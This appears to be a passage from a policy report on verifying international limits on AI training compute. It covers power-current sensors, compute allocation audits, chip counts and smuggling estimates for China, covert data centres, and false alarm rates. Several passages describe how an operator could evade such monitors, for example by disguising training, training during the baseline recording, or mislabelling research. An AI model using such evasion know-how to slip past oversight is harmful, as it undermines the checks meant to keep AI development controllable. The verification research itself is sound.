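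The inspector could instead estimate operations from electricity, multiplying the energy a chip uses by the number of operations it performs per unit of energy. The number of operations per unit of energy changes with the type of calculation, the amount of data moving to and from memory, and the temperature. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the time of day changed the training speed by 1% to 2%. As a third method, the inspector could check whether the pattern of power use over time fits the reported job.

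### Recognizing training from a chip's electric current

Kimpson (2026) tested the third method in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current going into a GPU, the type of chip that includes the H100, while the GPU was idle, training a model or running inference. The sensor was a Rogowski coil, which fits around a cable and measures changes in its current without cutting into the cable.

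Kimpson then built a statistical model of the current during permitted work, which in this experiment meant idling and inference, and had it flag anything that looked different. The method therefore needs no examples of forbidden training or of tricks for hiding it. Kimpson tried five such tricks, and the model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of current, or windows, that contained forbidden training, including training disguised by all five.

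In a continuous test, Kimpson alternated forbidden training with declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The delay is negligible for a compute cap, since an H100 at half speed would perform only about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations in three seconds. The false alarm rate matters more, especially if inspectors monitor thousands of chips.

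The monitor depends heavily on the recording that defines permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which any inspector would notice. It is more dangerous if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, because the monitor then learns to treat training as normal and can miss later training without raising any alarm on permitted work. To prevent this, the inspector would have to be sure what the chip was doing during the recording, perhaps by making the recording on a chip the inspector controls.

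These are strong results for a simple sensor, but a government could go beyond the five tricks that Kimpson tried. It could buy the same sensor and adjust its training software until the alarms stopped. The monitor also detects training without measuring the amount, so it suits a site where all training is forbidden. Where smaller runs are legal, the inspector could add up the hours of detected training and assume very high utilization to get an upper limit on the compute used.

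### Reporting how a company divides its computing

Confirming a cap on the share of a company's computing used for AI research requires records of all its computing. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, calls for "verified compute allocation disclosures". Companies would regularly report how much of their computing went to AI research, safety research and customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the breakdown was accurate and that the company had no undisclosed computing.

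*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this might work. The company logs every job, recording its chip-hours, the type of chip, the time, who ran it, and usually the model and data involved. It converts the hours to a common unit because newer chips do more computation per hour. AI classifiers and staff then decide which jobs improve the company's AI capabilities. These include experiments, data preparation, training better models, and any inference that supports such work. The company also estimates how much of its computing capacity sat idle. It then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those it didn't class as capabilities work. The auditor then checks the result.

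In one illustration, a company uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. Another 2% serves customers and also produces data that the company trains on. If the company agreed to slow down, capabilities research might take only 20% and serving customers 51%.

This method avoids some of the difficulty of counting operations. If a company does research and serves customers on the same kind of chip, an error in the chip's peak speed affects both equally, so the percentages don't change. But the auditor has to judge what each job is for, and Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition of capabilities work. They write that a company could mislabel an experiment as safety research or do some of its research on another company's chips, and they consider these two of the most worrying ways to cheat.

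Dean and Larsen think the basic system would fail under the pressure of a real slowdown, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a company that reported using 10% for AI research might be using 16%, or 60% more than a 10% cap would allow. That could still be much less than it would use without a cap. The same error would be far too large for the draft treaty's limit on individual runs. At a site with 100,000 H100s running at half speed, 6% of a month's work is nearly 8 × 10²⁴ operations, almost eight times the size of the largest legal run. This comparison is an inference from Dean and Larsen's figure, and they do not propose using their method this way.

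Their system also relies on penalties for false reports. They want companies to publish the figures through a channel that carries legal liability, such as financial disclosures. The threat of penalties may deter a company whose government wants it to obey, but it would do little if the government was helping the company cheat.

### Whether to verify only inference

An agreement could avoid measuring training runs by banning training at monitored sites and checking that the chips only run approved models. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) reports growing interest in this approach among researchers. Under *AI 2040*, a proposed plan for managing advanced AI, inspectors would verify inference first and training later. Checking inference would be easier because the inspector's question is closer to a yes or no, and because inference is easier to repeat exactly.

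Operators could also change the hardware to make training impractical. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests replacing the fast cables between racks of servers, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with connections that carry perhaps 100 megabytes a second. Chips in different racks would then exchange data about 4,000 times more slowly, which would severely hamper most large training runs. A model that fits within one rack could still answer questions, because the slower connections can easily carry text.

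Cryptography might eventually replace some of the repeated calculations. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic thinks such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. They would not be enough alone, because even if every response leaving a building had a valid proof, some of the chips inside could have been doing other work.

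Lui agrees that inference-only verification is useful but warns against devoting most of the technical and political effort to it. Checking training is probably harder but would allow some training to continue. The draft treaty requires checking training because it permits some runs under monitoring. Governments with inference-only tools could enforce a complete halt at declared sites more easily than a cap.

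Permitted inference can also help improve AI. A company could use an approved model to write training data for a covert site, or to do the research that MAIM's supporters want to deter. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, a commentary on an earlier MIRI draft treaty, said that as of August 2025 AI models did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to advance superintelligence much. It also warned that monitoring would become harder as models improved. Fifteen months later, Dean and Larsen count inference that supports AI research as capabilities work. To control that kind of inference, an inspector would have to know what people were asking the models to do, which a proof that the right model answered would not show.

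### How ready the tools are

Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that companies already sell the underlying technology for 15 of them. But he rated none as adequate against a highly capable state, the opponent that matters most in an agreement between great powers.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their wider set of methods. They expected that governments could get around the technical checks until researchers made substantial progress, and noted that most of the problems they listed were receiving little or no work. More people are working on them now. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss recomputation, sensors, cryptographic proofs and related methods.

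Even finished designs would take time to install. Baker and colleagues think inspectors may need a sensor or tap for every AI chip to keep margins of error small, which would mean making and fitting millions of devices. One per rack would be quicker and cheaper but less precise. They expect whistleblower programs and staff interviews to be available sooner, though nobody knows how well these would work against a determined government. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes analyzing the data through repeated calculation and physical monitoring until cryptographic proofs become practical.

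*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. If governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centers down and use inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off. Better tools would let operators switch the data centers back on for permitted work.

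## How complete must the information be for each aim?

The share of a rival's computing power that a government must find depends on the size of the activity it fears relative to the rival's total computing power. Finding two-thirds of the rival's chips may be enough to plan sabotage against a very large training run, but an inspector who has found 99% of them may still miss a run that exceeds a low compute cap.

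### A state with three million chips

Suppose a state has 3 million H100-equivalents, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and running at 40% utilization. It keeps 2.4 million at twelve large campuses, 200,000 at each, and 570,000 at smaller declared sites around the country. The remaining 30,000, or 1%, are at one covert site. The numbers are invented, although the total is close to one estimate of what China can use.

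The table shows how long different groups of these chips would need for two training runs. The smaller run, 10²⁶ FLOP, was at the frontier in February 2025. That month xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The larger run, 10²⁸ FLOP, would use about twenty times as much compute as Grok 4's training run.

| Chips taking part | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁸ FLOP |
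|---|---|---|---|
| Covert site alone | 30,000 | 96 days | 26 years |
| Everything except the twelve campuses | 600,000 | 5 days | 480 days |
| Whole stock | 3,000,000 | 23 hours | 96 days |

The covert site could exceed a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three months. Inspectors could monitor the other 2.97 million chips perfectly and still miss the violation.

A rival that only wants to prevent a run of 10²⁸ FLOP can ignore the covert site, which would need about 26 years to finish it. Destroying the twelve campuses would lengthen the run from about 96 days to about 480. Destroying ten might be enough, since that would delay the run by just over six months, the least that Delaney counts as successful sabotage.

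Both results come from the same ratio:

share of chips that can safely go unnoticed = feared FLOP ÷ FLOP the whole stock could do in the same period

In a year, the 3 million chips could do about 3.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A government worried about a 10²⁸ FLOP run within that year could overlook 26% of them. For an attacker, that 26% must also include any chips it knows about but cannot reach. An inspector enforcing a 10²⁶ FLOP cap could overlook only 0.26%, or about 7,900 chips. At the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 79 hidden chips would be enough for a violation.

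### When an attacker needs a nearly complete list too

The attacker's task is easier than the inspector's only while the feared training run is very large. If, as the previous section assumed, the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁸ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁷ after two years. The 600,000 chips outside the campuses could then train it in 54 days, faster than the whole stock could train it today. After four years, the covert site could train it alone in about four months, provided its operators knew the better methods, and the attacker would have to find the same 30,000 chips as the inspector.

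The 480-day figure also assumes that the surviving chips could work together on one run as efficiently as before. If each site had to work alone, and the covert site was the largest one left, the run would take 26 years, which would practically end the project. If the sites could work together, an attacker who wanted to stretch the run to five years would have to destroy 95% of the chips, leaving about 158,000. The target list would therefore have to include most of the scattered sites.

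In the MIRI study *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect advances in distributed training to let many data centers effectively act as one. They think several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could do a large training run together, and that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites. So far, the largest successful decentralized run has been about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. A government with fast cables between its own data centers could presumably manage a larger run.

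Neither side is likely to need a list of ordinary computers, because no government could secretly enlist enough of them to train a frontier model. The same post cites an estimate that training one on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

Automated AI research may be better suited to scattered chips than training is, because many copies of a model can presumably work on separate problems without constantly exchanging results. Some of the experiments they design might still need a large cluster. If scattered chips are enough, an intelligence recursion could continue at about a fifth of its former scale after the loss of all twelve campuses. An attacker trying to stop it would have to decide how much automated research is too much, and there is no agreed threshold.

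Both tasks get harder as the stock of chips grows. If the state had 30 million chips and the feared runs stayed the same size, an attacker could overlook only 2.6% of the chips and an inspector only 0.026%. The attacker may be less affected, because the runs it fears will probably grow too. But a cap stays the same until the parties change it, and runs of 10²⁶ FLOP are becoming common. Epoch AI projects that, if current trends continue, there will be about 30 notable models above that size by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

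### Counting a country's chips

An inspector who doesn't know where a covert site is can still try to work out that chips are missing. This takes two calculations:

expected stock = last count + chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips retired

missing chips = expected stock − chips that inspectors have found

Small errors matter a great deal here because the inspector has to subtract one large number from another. If the total calculated from the records is 3 million chips, give or take 5%, the margin of error is 150,000 chips, five times the 30,000 at the covert site. The inspector would need records accurate to within 1% to notice that those 30,000 were missing.

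Factories are the best place to start counting chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) includes inspections of chip plants to establish how many chips they make. Few plants would need inspecting, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). But inspectors who counted only the silicon wafers going into a plant would also need to know its yield, the share of chips that work. If a plant reported a yield of 40% when the true figure was 50%, it would have 25% more working chips than it admitted to. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the testing as well as the production.

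Sales and import records can then indicate where the chips went, especially when both buyer and seller deal openly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses company filings to estimate that China has legally bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents from foreign companies, and rates this figure as the most certain part of its count. The 90% range is still 395,000 to 570,000, partly because nobody knows exactly how many of Nvidia's older A100 chips went to China before American export controls began in 2022.

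Inspectors also have to see the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install security cameras to check that none leave. This could start at once if governments agreed to let the inspectors in. Later, chips could report their locations by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since the time a reply takes limits how far away a chip can be. The main weakness is that someone could extract the secret key a chip uses to identify itself and make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

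A recent audit shows how hard it can be to find known chips. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Chinese customers. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, recounts that Nvidia looked for them in late 2025 and found only about 86,000. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified substantially all of the chips, but it has not said how many were in those warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Even if the missing 50,000 were in warehouses all along, Nvidia at first failed to find more than a third of one customer's purchases, and a treaty inspector could easily have taken this for cheating.

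A state could also cheat by lying about which chips have worn out. ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burned out, so its total may be too high. If 5% of the invented state's chips, or 150,000, wore out each year, the state could fill the covert site by reporting 30,000 working chips as dead. To prevent this, inspectors could record serial numbers and watch the state destroy the chips it retires.

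### How uncertain the count is today

China is the obvious test, because outsiders have tried several times to count its chips without its help. ChinaTalk divides the total by source:

| Source of computing | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
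| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Used remotely in other countries | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backward from what China's AI models would need and also reached about 2.8 million. The match is encouraging, but the first analyst would still be shocked if the figure were accurate to much better than a factor of ten. The largest and least certain part is the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia and elsewhere abroad. An inspector who counted every chip in China would miss these, and an attacker who wanted to stop a Chinese project might have to strike a third country.

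Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed smuggling estimate, putting the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The analysts used two methods. First, they added up allegations from court cases and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000. They reduced this to allow for false claims and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. They thought investigators and journalists had probably found about 25% of the total, but that the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Second, they multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000.

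The range spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than forty times the covert site in the example. The range could also change quickly. When American prosecutors alleged that employees of the server maker Supermicro had diverted billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, ChinaTalk raised its estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000, an increase of more than twice what the covert site holds. Trade and procurement records reveal only a small part of the flow. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 suspicious shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million, and believes its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

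By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips provided about 3% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, but about a third of China's. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's computing power. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, which is defensible as a description of its share of the world total.

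Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, and some may be in data centers that run openly, such as those of a state telecom company. China could declare them under an agreement. The range therefore reflects outsiders' current uncertainty, and could shrink a lot if China cooperated. If China didn't cooperate, even an attacker would have reason to worry, because the 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the top of the range could complete a 10²⁸ run in about six months if they worked together.

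China's own production is somewhat easier to estimate. Epoch AI thinks Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of the computing power that Nvidia will ship this year, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* used very aggressive assumptions of 800,000 chips for 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time, and 2 million for 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 now matches that assumption, so outsiders may have been underestimating Huawei's production by half.

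Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by counting parts. AI chips usually need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce in China, so the memory supply limits how many chips Huawei can finish. An inspector could check factory reports the same way. But about half of Huawei's chips in 2026 use slower, more plentiful memory. Chinese companies had also stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks, which Epoch AI thinks were enough for between 1 and 2 million chips.

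In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia through 2030. An inspector would still have to count Huawei's chips carefully. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make around 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 with Chinese memory alone. Hiding 1% of one year's output would give China 10,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run within a year.

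### Looking for a hidden site

If the records suggest that chips are missing, someone still has to find them. The covert site in the example, with 30,000 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each, would draw about 45 megawatts. An intelligence agency might look for electricity use that known factories don't explain, or for cooling equipment on a building that shouldn't need it. But Epoch AI expects to overlook many sites below 100 megawatts, even when nobody is trying to hide them, and a government could put its chips beside a steelworks that already uses a lot of power. Sites are also getting harder to detect as chips become more efficient. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much computing per megawatt as the previous generation. A state that relied on Huawei would have to hide about 60,000 of the company's latest chips to match 30,000 H100s.

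Suppliers may notice signs of diversion sooner. A Bangkok company in the Supermicro case reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald points out that these would have needed over 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred. Anyone who compared the two figures could have suspected that the servers were going elsewhere. But suppliers can also be fooled. One smuggler's order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation, yet Epoch AI lists its 2,400 chips among those that dealers diverted to China.

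A site also needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might talk. Suppose 200 people know about it, and each independently has a 1-in-200 chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that someone reveals it is about 63% over a year, but only 23% during the 96 days of a 10²⁶ run. Over the 26 years of a 10²⁸ run, a leak would be almost certain. Real employees would also have the construction period in which to talk, but they may be much less likely to do so if their government threatens them. Scher and Thiergart nevertheless expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, and note strong precedent for them.

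Scher and Thiergart recommend that inspectors track chips through the supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centers. They argue that covert data centers may be hard to detect and that distributed training could make large ones unnecessary. Few companies make the chips, which would be the real target of an agreement. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data centers as a second check. Their advice is most useful for chips not yet made. For chips already in use, inspectors first need a reliable starting count, and the estimates for China show that they are far from having one.

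An attacker can't easily follow the same advice, because it would need the cooperation of the rival's suppliers, or spies among them. Even with a perfect count, it would not know where to strike, so its main job is still to find the large sites.

### How much Plan A expects to miss

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, contains the most ambitious public plan for dealing with hidden chips. In its recommended scenario, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. The two governments must first find existing chips and move them to sites that both can inspect.

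Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the plan's estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would help find the rest. The percentage is second-hand, from a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, so anyone relying on it should check it against the plan's supplement on covert projects. The estimate also assumes that both governments cooperate and open their suppliers' records to each other's auditors.

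Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5% first to all existing chips and then to China's alone, and the difference matters a great deal. If China hid 1.5% of a stock of 3 million H100-equivalents, it would have 45,000 and would need about 18 years to complete a 10²⁸ run under the example's assumptions. If one government hid 1.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which was roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, it would have about 300,000 and could finish in under three years. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will ship another 23 million in 2026, so 1.5% of the world's stock could soon be twice as large.

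The plan allows for some chips staying hidden. Astral Codex Ten reports the plan's calculation that a military project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. The two governments would therefore try to get what they wanted from the agreement before then. An attacker can ignore a small covert site for the same reason. Inspectors can tolerate some hidden chips if they aim to keep anyone from developing a dangerous capability before a certain date. But if they aim to confirm that nobody has exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, 45,000 hidden chips would be too many, because they could exceed that limit in about two months.

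The safe period depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Plan A would make all AI research public, so a covert project could use the best published methods without discovering them itself. Astral Codex Ten warns that if a university's computers could eventually train a dangerous AI, a few hidden supercomputers would be enough to defeat an agreement between governments that did not trust each other. *Additional research for Plan A* says that many of its authors had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain. It says further work could improve the estimate considerably and might also find new ways to detect or deter such projects.

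## How much error can each aim tolerate?

A state preparing to sabotage a rival's AI project can work with a rough count of the rival's chips, but it must be right about what a site is doing. An inspector checking a compute cap needs accurate counts. False alarms do less harm under a cap because they usually lead to a question or a visit. Even so, alarms must not arrive faster than inspectors can investigate them.

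### Imprecise figures and wrong judgments

An imprecise figure is slightly off, such as a chip count with a 5% error. A wrong judgment is a mistaken answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a site is training a forbidden model.

Suppose an attacker believes that a campus holds 200,000 H100s. If that estimate could be off by up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the campus holds between 143,000 and 280,000, which is a very large target either way. But if the campus only serves customers, attacking it would be a mistake even if the count were exact.

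A small measurement error can change an inspector's conclusion. Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP and the inspector measures a run at 9 × 10²⁵. If the measurement could be up to 5% too low, the run used at most about 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and was legal. If it could be 20% too low, the run might have used 1.1 × 10²⁶ and broken the cap. With errors of up to 20% in either direction, the inspector would have to question every run measured above 8 × 10²⁵, including many legal ones, to catch every violation, and ignore every run measured below 1.2 × 10²⁶ to avoid all false accusations.

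*Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* criticizes SALT II, the 1979 treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, for the same problem. The treaty let new missiles be up to 5% larger in volume than existing ones. The paper asks how anyone could check this when American estimates of the existing missiles' volume were reportedly uncertain by about 10%.

Usage accounting also leaves little room for error. Scher and Thiergart explain that the unexplained chip time must be too short for a forbidden run. If such a run would take 8% of a month's computing, the operator has to account for more than 92% of that computing, and any error in the accounts uses up part of the remaining 8%.

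### Misreading a rival under MAIM

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, describes both kinds of wrong judgment in the AI Frontiers article on MAIM's observability problem. In his false-alarm scenario, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. American officials activate their sabotage plans, and China may retaliate. A more accurate chip count would not prevent this, because the Americans' mistake is about what the chips are for.

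In the missed-threat scenario, American spies fail to notice that China has adopted a powerful new model design. China gets superintelligence first, and the United States loses its chance to respond. Arnold argues that chips, computing power and data centers are unreliable guides to progress, and that governments should also watch for better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways to learn from data.

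Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek built it with much less money and infrastructure than American companies used for their frontier models. Its developers partly credited better algorithms. According to a report Arnold quotes, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them, which suggests that American intelligence agencies had not warned them properly.

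R1 was far from superintelligence, so the episode shows that agencies can misjudge a rival's progress, but not that they would miss the kind of project MAIM is meant to stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1 took about four times the compute the draft treaty permits, so an inspector enforcing the treaty would not have needed to understand DeepSeek's algorithms. But if DeepSeek had trained an equally good model with a fifth of the compute R1 used, the run would have been legal.

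Arnold is most worried about a frightened government with incomplete evidence. It can wait for better information or attack, believing that even war would be less bad than permanent domination by its rival. Each side knows the other faces this choice, so each has a reason to attack first. A rival might also try to avoid sabotage by spreading false information that makes its project look less advanced than it is.

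Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argue that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the communication and transparency MAIM calls for would reduce the danger.

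They are right that governments would make these mistakes without MAIM too, so Arnold's argument is not a reason to prefer an unregulated race. But his argument does matter when choosing between MAIM and a cap, because the same misleading evidence could lead a government to sabotage under MAIM and to an inspection under a cap. Their reply also depends on the measures they recommend, because under the minimal version of MAIM a government might have only its own spies to check whether an alarm was real.

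### Why most alarms could be false

Even good intelligence produces mostly false alarms if real threats are rare. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of suspicious build-ups at rival data centers are real threats, and that a government's analysts raise the alarm for 90% of the real threats and 5% of the harmless build-ups. The table shows the results for 1,000 build-ups.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
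|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, are real. The analysts judge 95% of the build-ups correctly, but so many build-ups are harmless that a small error rate produces more false alarms than real ones. If 20% of the build-ups were real threats, about 82% of the same analysts' alarms would be real. A government therefore needs to know how common real threats are, but nobody has a record of past attempts at superintelligence from which to estimate this.

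A second source would reduce false alarms. If the government acted only when an equally accurate and fully independent source also raised the alarm, about 87% of the remaining alarms would be real, but it would miss nearly four of the 20 threats instead of two. In practice the sources might not be independent, because the same rumor or deception could mislead both a satellite analyst and an informant.

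A government might act on the weaker evidence anyway. At 27%, the odds are 49 to 18 against the alarm being real, so an attack would seem worthwhile to leaders who thought missing a real threat was more than about 2.7 times as bad as attacking a harmless project. Leaders could easily believe that if they expected a superintelligent rival to dominate them forever, which is the central fear behind MAIM. They would require less evidence the more seriously they took that fear.

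### What a government does after an alarm

Inspectors checking a compute cap can start with a much milder response. Baker and colleagues suggest they first ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. If the answer is inadequate, they can investigate the suspicious site more closely, for instance by checking a larger sample of its work or interviewing more of its staff. They can then ask to see normally confidential information. Scher and colleagues quote a treaty clause that lets any party request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another party's territory to settle doubts about compliance.

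In an emergency, Baker and colleagues would let inspectors demand that a country switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation, though they warn that this could be very expensive. At $2 an hour for each H100, a figure they use in another calculation, switching off 100,000 of them for a day would waste about $4.8 million of computing. That is a lot for a false alarm, but it is a tiny fraction of the cost of a destroyed data center, and the operator can switch the chips back on.

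In the example above, inspectors who visited every site with an alarm would find 18 real threats and make 49 unnecessary visits. A government that attacked all of those sites would hit 49 harmless projects, although its first mistaken attack might start a war before it reached the others.

Earlier treaties survived many reports of violations. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of ground-launched missiles. In *Presidential Report to the Congress*, Hafemeister, who worked on arms treaties for a Senate committee, reviews six Soviet violations that the American government later listed. For example, the Soviet Union moved missiles on their launchers when the treaty did not allow it, and left two missiles at a base from which it should have removed them. It changed how it moved missiles after the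 two sides discussed the matter in a joint commission. Hafemeister concludes that none of the six violations was militarily significant, whereas the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty.

A false alarm can still do political damage. In 1987 President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of a "likely" violation of a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. Hafemeister, then a technical adviser at the State Department, recalls that American agencies were split three to three over how to correct for geological differences between the American and Soviet test sites when estimating an explosion's size from its seismic waves. The American correction was much too low. In 1988 the two countries took measurements at the Soviet site, and in 1990 President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge. Hafemeister believes politics influenced the accusation, because it eased pressure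 on the United States to accept a complete test ban. The false accusation stood for about three years, but unlike a missile strike, it could be withdrawn.

MAIM's escalation ladder also allows for milder responses, and Hendrycks and Khoja think an early, limited one could warn a rival that it had crossed a line. This would make false alarms less dangerous, especially if the first step was only to gather more information. But Arnold notes that failed spy missions nearly caused dangerous escalation during the Cold War. A rival that found foreign software in its network might not be able to tell whether it was there to check an alarm or to prepare an attack.

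### Eleven thousand alarms an hour

False alarms from automatic monitoring could overwhelm inspectors. Kimpson's test of a sensor on a chip's power supply produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 100,000 chips each had an independent monitor with the same false alarm rate, inspectors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour (100,000 ÷ 8.8).

This estimate is weak because it rests on a single alarm. If false alarms occur at random at a constant average rate, one alarm in 8.8 hours is consistent with anything from about 290 to 63,000 alarms an hour across 100,000 chips, at 95% confidence. The rate could also differ between chips or change with their workload. A longer test on many chips would narrow the range. If Kimpson's rate was typical, a thousand chips doing known, permitted work for a day would probably produce more than 2,500 false alarms.

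Inspectors could also pool alarms instead of reacting to each one. A large training run uses many chips at once, while independent false alarms should be scattered. Suppose each false alarm lasts one minute. At 11,000 an hour, about 190 of the 100,000 chips would be giving false alarms at any moment, and that number would usually vary by only about 14. A hidden run on 1,000 chips would raise the total to nearly 1,200. Inspectors could ignore the usual 190 and investigate only a sustained increase.

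Pooling over time works similarly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter that measures a whole facility's power. When many chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between calculating, which uses more power, and exchanging results, which uses less. The detector checks five-minute windows for this rhythm. Its false alarm rate is 1% per window, so an honest site would set it off about three times a day.

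To judge a whole day, Kimpson and colleagues compare each window with 5,000 harmless ones. If *p* is roughly the share of harmless windows that look at least as much like training, the window gets a score of

*e* = 1 ÷ (2√*p*)

The test multiplies the scores and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A window in the most suspicious 1% scores 5, so five in a row would give 3,125 and trigger the alarm within 25 minutes. A typical harmless window has a *p* of about 0.5 and scores 0.7, which reduces the product. In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, the test raised three false alarms.

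Even with this caution, the test caught most hidden training. The best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried was to vary how much work the chips do between exchanges. Against it, the test caught 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day, but it would have missed 25 of the 200 runs however long the monitoring lasted. In small-scale training, the disguise required 93% more compute to produce an equally good model.

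Inspectors could also pool data across sites. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes a test that raises one alarm when the power use of several AI data centers moves together for long enough. This might help catch an operator who splits a forbidden run between sites, although a simultaneous rise in customer demand at several sites could also trigger the alarm.

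All this assumes that false alarms are mostly independent. A software update could set off thousands of monitors together, and some permitted work may always look like training. Kimpson and colleagues mention servers that process large batches of prompts in step. If a site does this every day, pooling will make the inspector increasingly confident, wrongly, that the site is training. They suggest listing each facility's known harmless rhythms and ignoring them, but an operator who knew the list could adjust its training to match one. Their results also come from simulations, and real false alarms may be more correlated. Inspectors would therefore need to test the system at real sites, and would still have to visit some of them.

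### How much doubt is acceptable

No inspector can rule out every violation, so arms-control officials developed a standard for when verification is good enough. During the Senate hearings on the INF Treaty, the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze defined "effective verification" as the ability to detect any militarily significant Soviet violation of the treaty's limits "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". The treaty could therefore succeed even if violations too small to change the military balance went undetected.

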